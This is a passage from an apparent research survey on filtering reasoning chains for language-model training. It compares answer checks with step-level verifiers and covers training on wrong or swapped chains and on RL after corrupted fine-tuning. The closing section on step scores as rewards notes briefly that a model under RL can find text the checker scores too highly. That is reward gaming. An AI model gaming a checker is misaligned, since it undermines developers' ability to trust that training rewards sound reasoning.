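Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same chains, by contrast, worked better with both filters than with the step filter alone, presumably because it trains the model to imitate wrong final answers when the chains contain them. But SFT lowered accuracy below that of the model before fine-tuning, and using chains from the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered it further. The experiment therefore gives developers who plan ordinary SFT no reason to drop the answer check.

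### Five rounds of checked arithmetic

Filtering may matter more when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, because each round can pass its errors to the next. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested this on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. In each round the model wrote eight solutions per problem, a filter chose which to keep, and the model trained on those. The method, called Verified Self-Improvement, keeps a solution only if it passes four checks:

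1. The final answer matches the reference.
2. At least 80% of the sums that a program can find in the text are correct.
3. No quantity with the same name changes by more than half between mentions more than two steps apart.
4. The numbers make sense, so that a count of people, for example, is a whole number and not negative.

| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
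| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Majority answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| All four checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

After one round of filtering and training, answer-only filtering was slightly ahead, although repeated runs can differ by a point or two. Filtering with step checks was clearly ahead only from the third round onward.

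The advantage also carried over to 500 harder mathematics problems not used in training. The model trained with all four checks reached 51.2% on these by the fifth round, compared with 46.2% for answer-only filtering and 45.5% at the start.

In the first round the checks rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. Some of these may have been sound, although Zhang calls them lucky guesses. About 16% failed the arithmetic check, 13% the check on named quantities and 8% the check for sensible numbers. The check on named quantities can reject good reasoning. A solution might correctly say that there are 20 apples and, four steps later, only 5, because someone has eaten the rest. A solution in which the model notices and corrects its own mistake could also fail. Zhang estimates from a hand audit that such false rejections are rare, at 1.8% to 3.5%, but the audit covered only 100 solutions.

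The checks also miss errors. In Zhang's example, a solution contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but still gives the right answer, 45. If it also contained four correct calculations, 80% of its calculations would be correct and it would pass. A solution in which the program finds no calculations passes the arithmetic check automatically. About a fifth of the right-answer solutions in the first round passed this way.

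The unfiltered condition is a poor baseline because it used only one solution per problem, or 7,473 solutions, while answer-only filtering kept 46,836 and the full checks kept 30,983. The model's decline without a filter could therefore come partly from less varied data. The comparison between answer-only filtering and the full checks is more convincing because the full checks did better with a third less data in the first round.

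### What would replace these checks in prose?

The first Shelley chain would pass all four because its final answer is right and it contains no sums, repeated quantities or impossible counts. On most prose, Verified Self-Improvement would become answer-only filtering.

A version for prose would need to replace each calculation with a comparison between a claim and a source. To catch contradictions, it would have to recognise that "she", "Mary Shelley" and "the author" are the same person, which it can't do by matching names. Simple constraints would still be useful. Nobody dies before they are born, for example, and a legal deadline can't fall before the event that starts it. But the year 1822 violates no such constraint, so the system would have to catch most errors by comparing claims with sources.

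The 80% threshold would make little sense, because the whole conclusion can depend on one false date. The rule for unchecked text would also matter much more, because accepting every step the checker can't handle lets most flaws through, while rejecting all of those steps could remove most of the data. The solver-based checker in the third section passed only 15% of tax-law chains, even with help from a language model.

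Checking steps against a source does seem to improve the data when the source is readily available. *Bootstrapping Grounded Chain-of-Thought in Multimodal LLMs for Data-Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) describes a method in which a model answering questions about charts marks the part of the chart it relies on. In a hand audit, 33 of 64 reasoning chains were correct when the method had checked only the answers, compared with 57 of 64 when it had also checked the marked areas. A legal equivalent might check each quotation against the cited paragraph, although the paragraph would usually need more interpretation than a bar in a chart.

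### Judging a step without hindsight

A judge that reads a whole chain knows where each step leads, so it may excuse a weak step that ends in a plausible conclusion. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, try to prevent this with causal stepwise evaluation, or CaSE. For step $k$, the judge sees only the question $Q$ and the earlier steps:

$$\text{Eval}_{\text{aspect}}(\text{Step}_k \mid Q,\ \text{Step}_1, \dots, \text{Step}_{k-1}).$$

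It assesses whether each step addresses a necessary part of the problem (relevance) and follows logically from the earlier steps (coherence).

Hiding the later steps helped weaker judges most. On school mathematics problems labelled by teaching experts, it raised the share of steps correctly classified as right or wrong from 63% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 90% to 93% for GPT-4o. But on relevance and coherence, the two aspects that CaSE uses to filter training data, both models' accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

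To test the filter, Do and colleagues started with 159,000 solutions written by a Gemini model. They selected 1,000 in which every step passed both tests and used them for SFT. They compared the results with those from training on s1K, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had chosen from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality.

| Size of trained model | Accuracy after s1K | Accuracy after CaSE selection |
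|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.9% | 24.4% |
| 32 billion | 30.0% | 36.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 competition problems, each attempted three times. If so, the CaSE models got 2, 5 and 6 more answers right out of 90. That would be weak evidence on its own, but the CaSE selection also beat both s1K and random selection on a broader mathematics test and on graduate-level science questions.

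The result shows that selecting for relevance and coherence can help SFT, but it doesn't show that removing false statements helps. The first Shelley chain would probably pass this filter despite giving the wrong year for her death, because the date is relevant, no earlier step contradicts 1822, and the conclusion follows. The second chain should fail because her nationality and the tower's location don't determine the answer.

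In a second experiment, Do and colleagues deleted individual weak steps from 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. This also raised accuracy, but generally by less than selecting whole solutions. A possible reason is that deleting a step leaves a gap in the argument. *WebSTAR* (2025), a project on models that operate websites, avoids such gaps by leaving the weak steps in the text and not training the model to write them:

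$$-\sum_{n} m_n \log \pi_\theta(\text{step}_n \mid \text{earlier steps}).$$

Here $m_n$ is 1 if a grading model gave step $n$ a high score and 0 otherwise. Training on about half the steps this way consistently gave better results than training on every step of the successful attempts. With the first Shelley chain, the false date would stay in the model's context, but the model would not learn to produce it and would still learn the valid inference that follows. This approach could help with long legal or medical arguments, which a whole-chain filter would usually discard for one bad step.

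### Filters for prose without a search tool

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, compared answer-only filtering with a stricter test on multiple-choice questions. In their method, CREST, a model reads a reasoning chain and then answers follow-up questions that ask whether each option is correct. A chain enters the training set if it gives the right answer and leads to enough correct follow-up answers.

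| Trained model and filter | ReClor (logical reading) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, right answers | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, consistent chains | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 7B, right answers | 66.9% | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 7B, consistent chains | 67.9% | 84.2% | 80.5% |

The gains are small, from 0.5 to 1.7 points, but they appear in all six comparisons, even though the models trained on less data. A moderate filter worked best. For Llama, accuracy on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA peaked when the filter let a chain fail up to two follow-up questions.

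This test doesn't evaluate individual steps. It should catch vague chains, such as the one in the second section that restated a question and then answered "meeting", because they don't help the model decide about the other options. It would miss a false exclusion, in which a chain gives a bad reason for ruling out a wrong option, because the model would still correctly reject that option.

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak also trained Llama on the answers alone. This model scored 77.4% on ReClor, compared with 69.5% for the best model trained on reasoning chains. On the other two test sets, the difference was at most about a point. Training on filtered chains can therefore work better than training on chains chosen in other ways, but still worse than training on answers alone.

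Feng and colleagues tested step-by-step filtering in biomedicine with VeriCoT, a solver-based checker. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reasoning chains, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on either randomly chosen chains or chains that passed the checker. The pass rate is the share of the fine-tuned model's own chains that VeriCoT accepted.

| Training data | BioASQ accuracy | BioASQ pass rate | ProofWriter accuracy | ProofWriter pass rate |
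|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.4% | 22.8% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| Random chains | 78.5% | 22.9% | 47.3% | 24.6% |
| Verified chains | 79.7% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 23.2% |

Training on verified chains raised accuracy, but it didn't make the model's own reasoning pass verification more often than training on random chains. Feng and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to the larger share of right answers among verified chains. The figures from the third section fit this explanation. Among the chains that Claude wrote for ProofWriter, 94% of the verified ones had right answers, compared with 76% overall. For BioASQ, the figures were 84% and 81%, and the gain from verification was also smaller. Filtering by final answer might have worked just as well, so the step checker is most useful here when there is no answer key.

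The pass rate rose most when Feng and colleagues added training on pairs of chains for the same question, one that passed the checker and one that failed. The rate reached 26.8% on BioASQ, where it had barely moved before, and 27.8% on ProofWriter, with almost no change in accuracy. The model may need examples of rejected chains to learn to avoid producing them.

To train the finance model in *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove reasoning chains that reached the right answer by luck rather than logic. For later reinforcement learning (RL), they had another model rewrite multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which makes guessing harder. The finished model clearly beat one trained only by RL, but it had also received extra financial texts and fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

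Other recent projects use similar filters. In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) discard wrong answers, then chains whose reasoning contradicts the output. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping only examples with full marks on five measures of quality. The use of these filters in several projects is weak evidence that they help, since developers may adopt them simply because they seem sensible.

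There appear to be no controlled comparisons in law. Feng and colleagues checked tax-law reasoning chains, but their training results cover only biomedicine and artificial rules. ReClor is the closest substitute because its graduate entrance exam questions test the analysis of short arguments, but they require no knowledge of statutes or cases.

### An early warning about right-answer data

In 2024, before most of these projects, Setlur, Garg and colleagues showed in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that training on solutions with flawed steps can harm a model even when the final answers are right. Working with mathematics problems and 7-billion-parameter models, they first fine-tuned a model on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then collected that model's own right-answer solutions and inserted spurious steps, meaning steps that usually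 led the model to a wrong answer. Every altered solution still ended with the right answer, so an answer check would have kept them all. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that wrote the originals, and often produced similar bad steps.

Setlur and colleagues explain this as a false association. A model that sees a useless step followed by a good one learns to write the useless step first. The solution still reaches the right answer on the training problem but may not on a new one.

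When Setlur and colleagues kept the same problems but increased the number of solutions with correct answers from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They attribute this to bad steps that the answer check missed. Repetition could also be responsible, since the larger sets contained many more solutions to each problem.

Setlur and colleagues found that wrong solutions are useful for training. They sampled continuations from each step of a wrong solution to find the first step from which the model was unlikely to recover, then trained the model to prefer a correct solution over that step. This worked about as well as having eight times as many synthetic problems, while adding the model's own solutions that reached the right answer was equivalent to having only about twice as many.

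"She died in 1822" would count as harmless under this definition of a bad step, as it would under the rollout labels in the fifth section. The experiment is therefore good evidence that steps that derail the reasoning make poor training data, but weak evidence about false statements that don't change the answer.

### What else changes when a filter removes chains?

The next table compares the main results. Only the rows for mathematics after one and five rounds directly compare step-level checks with answer-only filtering and give figures for both.

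| Experiment | Data without the reasoning filter | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions, step-wise RL | Unfiltered chains | Lower | Highest on all test sets | Perhaps difficulty |
| School mathematics, round 1 | Right answers | 84.8% | 84.2% | A third fewer chains |
| School mathematics, round 5 | Right answers | 85.8% | 91.0% | Number and variety of chains |
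| ReClor, Llama 3 8B | Right answers | 64.4% | 66.1% | Fewer chains |
| BioASQ | Random chains | 78.5% | 79.7% | More right answers |
| ProofWriter | Random chains | 47.3% | 51.1% | More right answers |
| Mathematics, 32B model | Hard and varied examples | 30.0% | 36.7% | Choice of questions, perhaps length |

A strict filter leaves less training data, which is usually a disadvantage. SWiRL's accuracy kept improving as the number of chains rose from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. But extra solutions to the same question can hurt. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a small model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem and a verifier checked them. Training on one accepted solution per problem worked better than training on all of them. A filter can therefore help partly by removing repetition, even if it is bad at finding errors.

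*VeriSciQA* (2025) separates the effect of data quality from that of quantity by comparing training sets that each contain 20,272 question-answer pairs about scientific figures. Training on unfiltered pairs lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while training on pairs checked against the text raised it by 0.2, and training on pairs also checked against the image raised it by 2.1. The checks cover questions and answers rather than reasoning steps, but the results show that quality can matter when quantity is constant.

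Two training sets of the same size can still differ in difficulty, because filters tend to keep chains for questions that are easy for the model. Developers can compensate by generating more attempts at hard questions, which Yu and colleagues say the DART-Math project does. A better-controlled experiment would use the same questions in both training sets and vary only the chain for each.

The length of the answers a filter keeps could make results better or worse. Step filters favour short chains, as the previous section's calculation showed. Yet in *OpenThoughts* (2025), a large study of how to build reasoning data, keeping the longest answers was the best filter for science questions. For mathematics, no filter beat a random choice of the same number of answers. Training on all the answers worked about as well as any filter, so the project stopped filtering answers. Its largest gains came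 from choosing better questions and a better teacher model. The study suggests that developers should look at the questions and the teacher first. Its filters judged whole answers, though, so checking steps could still help.

The effect of diversity is harder to separate from that of correctness. In Zhang's experiment, solutions to the same problem became more alike with each round. Their similarity score reached 0.64 without a filter, 0.41 with the answer check and 0.35 with all four checks. The step checks may have kept the solutions varied by stopping the model from settling on a few shortcuts, or the variety may itself explain part of the gain in accuracy. Testing this would require two sets of chains with the same error rate but different amounts of variety.

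How a chain is written also affects how much a model learns from it. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on one solution per problem, it learned more from solutions by a similar model than from those by GPT-4 and Gemini. They found that the base model already assigned the similar model's solutions a higher probability, which probably made them easier to learn from. A filter that favours familiar wording could raise accuracy for this reason alone.

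*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) varies only whether the model writing the chains sees the answer and a request to reason towards it, keeping the problems, the writing model and the answer filter the same. Training on chains written towards a known answer sharply lowered accuracy. These chains often state the answer early and then justify it. The request to justify the answer caused the drop, rather than the answer simply being in the prompt.

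A step filter might miss this fault too, since every sentence in such a chain could be true. A judge that assesses each step using only the steps before it, as in CaSE, has a better chance of catching it, because an answer that appears in the second step has almost no earlier reasoning to support it.

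## Can models learn from reasoning whose steps are wrong?

Researchers have also deliberately trained models on wrong steps. These models often answer new questions about as well as models trained on correct steps. SWiRL's gain from including chains with wrong answers, described in the previous section, is consistent with this result. If this held for every task, strict step filtering would waste developers' money and discard useful data.

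### Wrong steps in question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) describes the experiment closest to ordinary prose tasks. Each question comes with a text that contains the answer. One text lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, and the question is who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

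For each training question, a program wrote a two-step chain. One step names the type of question (here, one job "during" another), and the other quotes the fact that answers the question. The program also wrote a wrong version, with the wrong type and a wrong fact. For this question, the wrong chain might quote a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but the training example would still end with the correct answer, the History Museum. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each model on the correct chains, on the wrong chains, or on the answers alone.

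The table shows accuracy on new questions. CoTemp QA has questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO has real search queries with web pages, and bAbI has simple reading and deduction exercises.

| Test set | Model | Answers alone | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
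| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

On CoTemp QA, the two small models scored 11 and 6 points higher when trained on wrong steps than on correct ones. But correct steps did better in four of the seven rows, including the only row with a larger model. In five rows, models trained on answers alone did better than models trained on correct chains. Most of these questions evidently don't need such chains, which may be why it mattered so little whether the steps were correct.

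Some of the "wrong" chains may also have been partly right. On MARCO, models trained to quote the wrong passage later quoted the right one more often than models trained on correct passages. For Qwen, the rates were 52.5% and 40.6%. Either the measure is loose or some of the supposedly wrong passages were relevant.

Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct steps led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. This figure appears to be the share of all test problems on which the chain and the answer were both right, so it is low whenever models write few correct chains, even if most of those chains end in the right answer. On bAbI, models trained on correct steps found the right facts for only 24.7% of problems, and the chain and the answer were both right for 22.6%, so at least nine in ten correct chains ended in the right answer. In another 71.5% of problems, the answer was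 right but the chain was wrong, even though the models had trained only on correct chains.

### Steps from an unrelated problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired each training problem with the chain from another. Their models, with about 380 million parameters, learned from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The chain for each maze was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares it considered and their distances. The researchers shuffled these logs among the mazes but kept the correct path as each maze's answer.

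| Training data | Mazes of the training type | Cave-like mazes of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes, answers alone | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching mazes, correct chains | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching mazes, swapped chains | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall mazes, correct chains | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped chains | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The chains mattered a great deal here, unlike in question answering. The model trained on answers alone solved only 10% of the mazes. But training on chains that described a different maze worked at least as well as training on chains that described the right one. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, gave broadly similar results.

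Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped chains in a smaller training set. This test is more relevant to filtering, because real training data usually mixes good and bad chains. A small share lowered accuracy, and accuracy recovered only as swapped chains became the great majority. They argue that consistency matters more than meaning, because a model can learn to ignore chains that are always irrelevant, but not chains that are usually informative and occasionally wrong. If the same holds for prose, the favourable results for fully corrupted data are weak evidence about a dataset in which 10% or 20% of chains are flawed.

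### Chains that end in the wrong answer

Swapped logs are artificial, and developers more often have to decide what to do with a teacher model's failed attempts, which answer-only filtering discards. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned two copies of each of several models, one on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and the other on the 25,778 with wrong answers.

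On mathematics tests, the models trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and achieved 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. They also improved on the training problems. A 4-billion-parameter model, for example, went from about 13% to 34.6% on problems for which it had seen only wrong answers, so it hadn't simply memorised the mistakes. The copy trained on right answers reached 36.4%. On MMLU-Pro, whose exam questions include law and health, training with the standard loss on wrong answers instead of right ones changed accuracy by −1.9 to +3.5 points.

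Yu and colleagues conclude that the model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly learns a way of working from the chains, such as breaking up a problem and continuing a long derivation. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't compare correct steps with wrong ones. A long solution can have a wrong answer because of a single wrong step. The steps in the solutions with right answers weren't checked either, so some of them are presumably wrong too.

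*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, the advantage of familiar wording described in the previous section. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B learned more from a larger Gemma model's solutions with wrong answers than from correct human solutions. Rewriting the human solutions in a model's wording also raised accuracy. A wrong chain in a familiar style can therefore teach a model more than a correct one in an unfamiliar style, but that is no reason to prefer it to a correct chain in the familiar style.

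Their results on Countdown make that comparison. In this puzzle, the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, and the untrained models could hardly solve any. With equal numbers of examples from the same writer, wrong-answer chains produced about half the accuracy of right-answer ones:

| Trained model | Right-answer chains | Wrong-answer chains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 16% |
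| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34% | 18% |

Training on incorrect reasoning chains seems to work best when the model already has most of the ability and only needs to learn how to use it. That would be a poor assumption to make about a small model learning a specialised area of law.

The effect of including wrong solutions may also depend on task difficulty. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found no significant difference overall between training on only correct mathematics solutions and training on a mix of correct and incorrect ones. Correct solutions were better by about 5 points for easy tasks, and the mix was better by under 2 points for hard ones. The gain on hard tasks is weak evidence because it comes from a subset of a competition with only 30 problems.

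*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from keeping chains with wrong answers. To teach reasoning models to write shorter chains, the team trained on 1,000 of the model's own chains, then repeated the training with only the 421 that had right answers. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.3% on the AIME 2025 competition and from 53.3% to 33.3% on HMMT 2025. According to Fan and colleagues, the filter had removed most of the long, exploratory chains on hard problems.

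This result is weaker than it looks. The filter removed more than half of the training data. Each competition has 30 problems, so the drops amount to two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. In the same paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model trained with the full method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. That HMMT score is slightly below the filtered model's 33.3%, so the whole six-problem drop could be noise. The original model, before any of this training, scored 73.3% on AIME, well above both versions.

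### Repairing corrupted training with RL

Damage from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matters less if later reinforcement learning (RL) can undo it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested whether it can, using OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K school mathematics. They collected the model's own mistakes, sorted them into six types, and wrote a program that inserts them into correct solutions. In one solution, the program changes the product of six and two to 10.41722 and carries the error through later steps, giving a class of 15.626 students.

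The researchers put each of the six error types in the first or last equation, varied whether the chain, the answer or both were wrong, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples in 10% increments. That gives 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 corrupted training sets, plus a clean one. In the scores below, a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is right.

| Training before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
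|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Fully corrupted solutions, average | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight wrong sums | Not comparable | 69.3% |
| None | Not comparable | 35.0% |

Even the worst of the 360 corrupted starting points finished less than 2 points below the clean one. The "wrong sums" are minimal examples. In one, the problem is 655 + 115, and both the written step and the final answer give 26. Training on eight of them prepared the model for RL better than training on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn form from SFT and reasoning from RL, and that strict filtering of steps may matter less than reliable answer checks during RL.

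Part of that form is the answer format. The grader accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker at the end, so a model that doesn't know the format can lose marks for correct arithmetic. Eight examples are enough to teach a format. The researchers also suggest that long training on full solutions made the model explore less during RL, which would explain why the eight examples worked better.

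Of the three kinds of corruption, correct chains with wrong answers lowered accuracy most before RL, and wrong chains with right answers lowered it least. Answer-only filtering lets through only this last kind, so the average fall to 13.8% overstates the harm from these false positives, though they still did some. *EntroCoT* (2026) also reports that training on mathematics solutions with right answers and wrong steps harms models, which agrees with the finding by Setlur and colleagues described in the previous section.

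RL corrected the answers, but Misra and colleagues did not check whether it also corrected the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues checked this for mazes. After RL, the model trained on swapped chains solved 99.5% of the branching mazes, but none of its chains were valid. For the model trained on correct chains for random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its right answers with a valid chain fell from 81% to 43%. Rewarding only the answer does not train a model to keep its steps meaningful.

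### Where swapped chains stop working

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) is the best test of how far these findings extend, though it shares two authors with the maze study. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on synthetic school mathematics. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then ask for the number of organs per marsh. A program generates the problems, so the correct quantities for each step are known, and the researchers can control how many operations a problem needs.

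The training problems needed up to 15 operations. When the training chains came from unrelated problems, the model still answered 82% of new problems in this range correctly. But almost half of those new problems needed four operations or fewer. With equal numbers of problems at each length, the average would be about 63%. The next table shows accuracy by length, and its last two columns cover problems longer than any in training.

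| Training chains | 4 operations | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 100% | 66.4% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No chain | 100% | 84.6% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

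A program that always answers zero would score about 15%, because the arithmetic is modulo 23 and multiplying by zero gives another zero. The model with swapped chains had therefore learned almost nothing about long problems, and it did worse than the model with no chain. On short problems, both models could work out the answer without writing anything useful, which is probably why the swapped chains seemed harmless in the overall average.

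The scrambled chains are better evidence against strict filtering. When the first tenth of the sentences in each chain was scrambled, the model learned to write the same gibberish, so none of its chains passed the checker. Yet it was as accurate as the model trained on clean chains, even on problems longer than any in training. A strict step filter would have thrown out all of those training examples. However, the scrambled sentences still contained the names and numbers in jumbled order, and the rest of each chain was intact. Scrambling 30% of the sentences lowered accuracy on fifteen-operation problems by 24 points.

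### What do the steps contribute?

Extra computation may explain why swapped chains helped in mazes and not in arithmetic. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more computation, even if the tokens mean nothing. However, this extra work mostly happens in parallel. When a problem requires a long series of steps that each depend on the last, the model eventually has to write down an intermediate result before it can continue. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which repeated filler tokens worked almost as well as real reasoning on a task with parts that can run in parallel, but did not seem to replace step-by-step reasoning. Puduppully's group suggests that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas the harder arithmetic problems needed a longer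 sequence of operations.

The claim that form matters more than content also depends on what counts as form. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), deleting steps, shuffling them or inserting steps from other problems hurt training far more than wrong content inside the steps did. The paper classes all three changes as damage to "structure". But a test of logical support should reject a chain with shuffled or missing steps, since its conclusions no longer follow from what came before. The swapped chains kept their logical order, because each was a coherent solution to some other problem.

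The evidence that models learn from the form of reasoning partly supports checking inferences, but gives less support to checking facts. It fits the gains from CaSE, the filter in the previous section that checked relevance and coherence but not truth. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also found that deleting wrong calculations from long chains can break their coherence. This may be why deleting weak steps helped less than selecting whole solutions in the CaSE experiments.

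### How much carries over to law and medicine?

None of these experiments trained a model on false statements about the world and then tested whether it had learned them. Each maze or arithmetic problem contains its own facts, as do the texts in Bhambri and colleagues' questions. Yu and colleagues tested on law and health questions, but the wrong reasoning chains in that comparison were about mathematics.

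The first Shelley chain could teach a model to compare dates before answering, but it could also teach the false claim that Mary Shelley died in 1822. Comparing dates helps with thousands of questions, while the false date matters only for a few, such as whether she was alive in 1840, so it would barely change average accuracy on a benchmark. Similarly, a medical model might learn that a symptom rules out a disease when it doesn't. This would cause harm only to patients whose diagnosis depends on that symptom.

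The length of the reasoning should matter too. A model trained on bad chains may still do well on a question that needs two or three facts, which resembles the short arithmetic problems. A tax calculation or a long legal analysis, where many conclusions depend on earlier ones, is probably more like the long problems. The figure of fifteen operations doesn't translate directly into prose, especially since larger models can do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

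Model size also limits the evidence. Outside the studies by Yu and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues, which used reasoning chains with wrong final answers rather than chains in which every step was wrong, most models had under 2 billion parameters. On CoTemp QA, the advantage of wrong steps disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter model.

RL is also a less dependable remedy for reasoning written in prose. Misra and colleagues had a correct numerical answer for every training problem, and they expect their result to extend to other fields "with verifiable outcomes". A legal memo has no such answer, and although a multiple-choice exam does, rewarding only the answer would reward the same flawed chains that answer-only filtering lets through. RL could therefore strengthen the errors that SFT introduced.

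Above all, these studies mostly measure answers, but people in law and medicine often need the reasoning too. The medical model in the second section gave more right answers after training, but a larger share of its steps contained factual errors. Training only on correct chains doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In the synthetic mathematics study, the model trained this way wrote an invalid chain for 31.6% of its right answers on problems with 23 operations. About half of those chains had no errors in format or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the chains with the problem.

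Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that people should stop reading such chains as thoughts. In their view, the tokens may help the model reach an answer even if they mean nothing to a reader. Their argument does not cover explanations that a model writes after it has answered. A developer who accepts it could tolerate wrong steps in training chains and check the separate explanation instead. Bhambri and colleagues found some support for separating the chains used for training from the explanations shown to readers. Fine-tuning on long chains from DeepSeek-R1 gave the best accuracy for most of their models. They also showed 100 people one kind of chain each, and participants found the R1 chains hardest to follow. Participants gave the highest ratings to the short, correct chains that had produced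 the lowest accuracy.

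## What happens when step checks are used as rewards?

A filter judges reasoning only before training starts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model keeps writing new chains of reasoning during training, and the checker's verdict on each one changes what it writes next. The model can therefore train on reasoning that no teacher wrote, but it also has many chances to find text that the checker scores too highly.

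### How a step score enters the reward

In a common setup, the model writes several chains for the same question, and each chain gets a reward. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward to get that chain's advantage. It then makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and chains with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes three chains for the Shelley question. Chain A gives the correct date of death, 1851, and answers "no". Chain B gives the false date, 1822, and also answers "no". Chain C gives the correct date of death but puts the tower's opening in 1839, so it answers "yes". A checker scores every step from 0 to 1, and the lowest step score is 0.9 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.2 in C. The table shows each chain's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

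| Reward rule | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.67) |
| Right answer plus lowest step score | 1.9 (+0.83) | 1.1 (+0.03) | 0.2 (−0.87) |
| Right answer, but only if every step passes | 1 (+0.67) | 0 (−0.33) | 0 (−0.33) |

Rewarding only the answer reinforces 1822 as strongly as 1851. Adding the step score removes nearly all the reinforcement of the false date but doesn't discourage it. Counting the step score double would discourage chain B by lowering its advantage to −0.27. Requiring every step to pass also discourages chain B, but it gives a chain with one error the same reward as a chain with ten.

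All three rules give the whole chain one number, so training also makes the true sentences in a rejected chain less likely. Developers can avoid this by crediting each step separately.

### Sums reward padding

A step's credit normally includes the rewards of later steps, because an early step can set up or spoil what follows. If step $i$ has reward $r_i$, the usual credit for step $t$ in a chain of $n$ steps is

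$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i,$$

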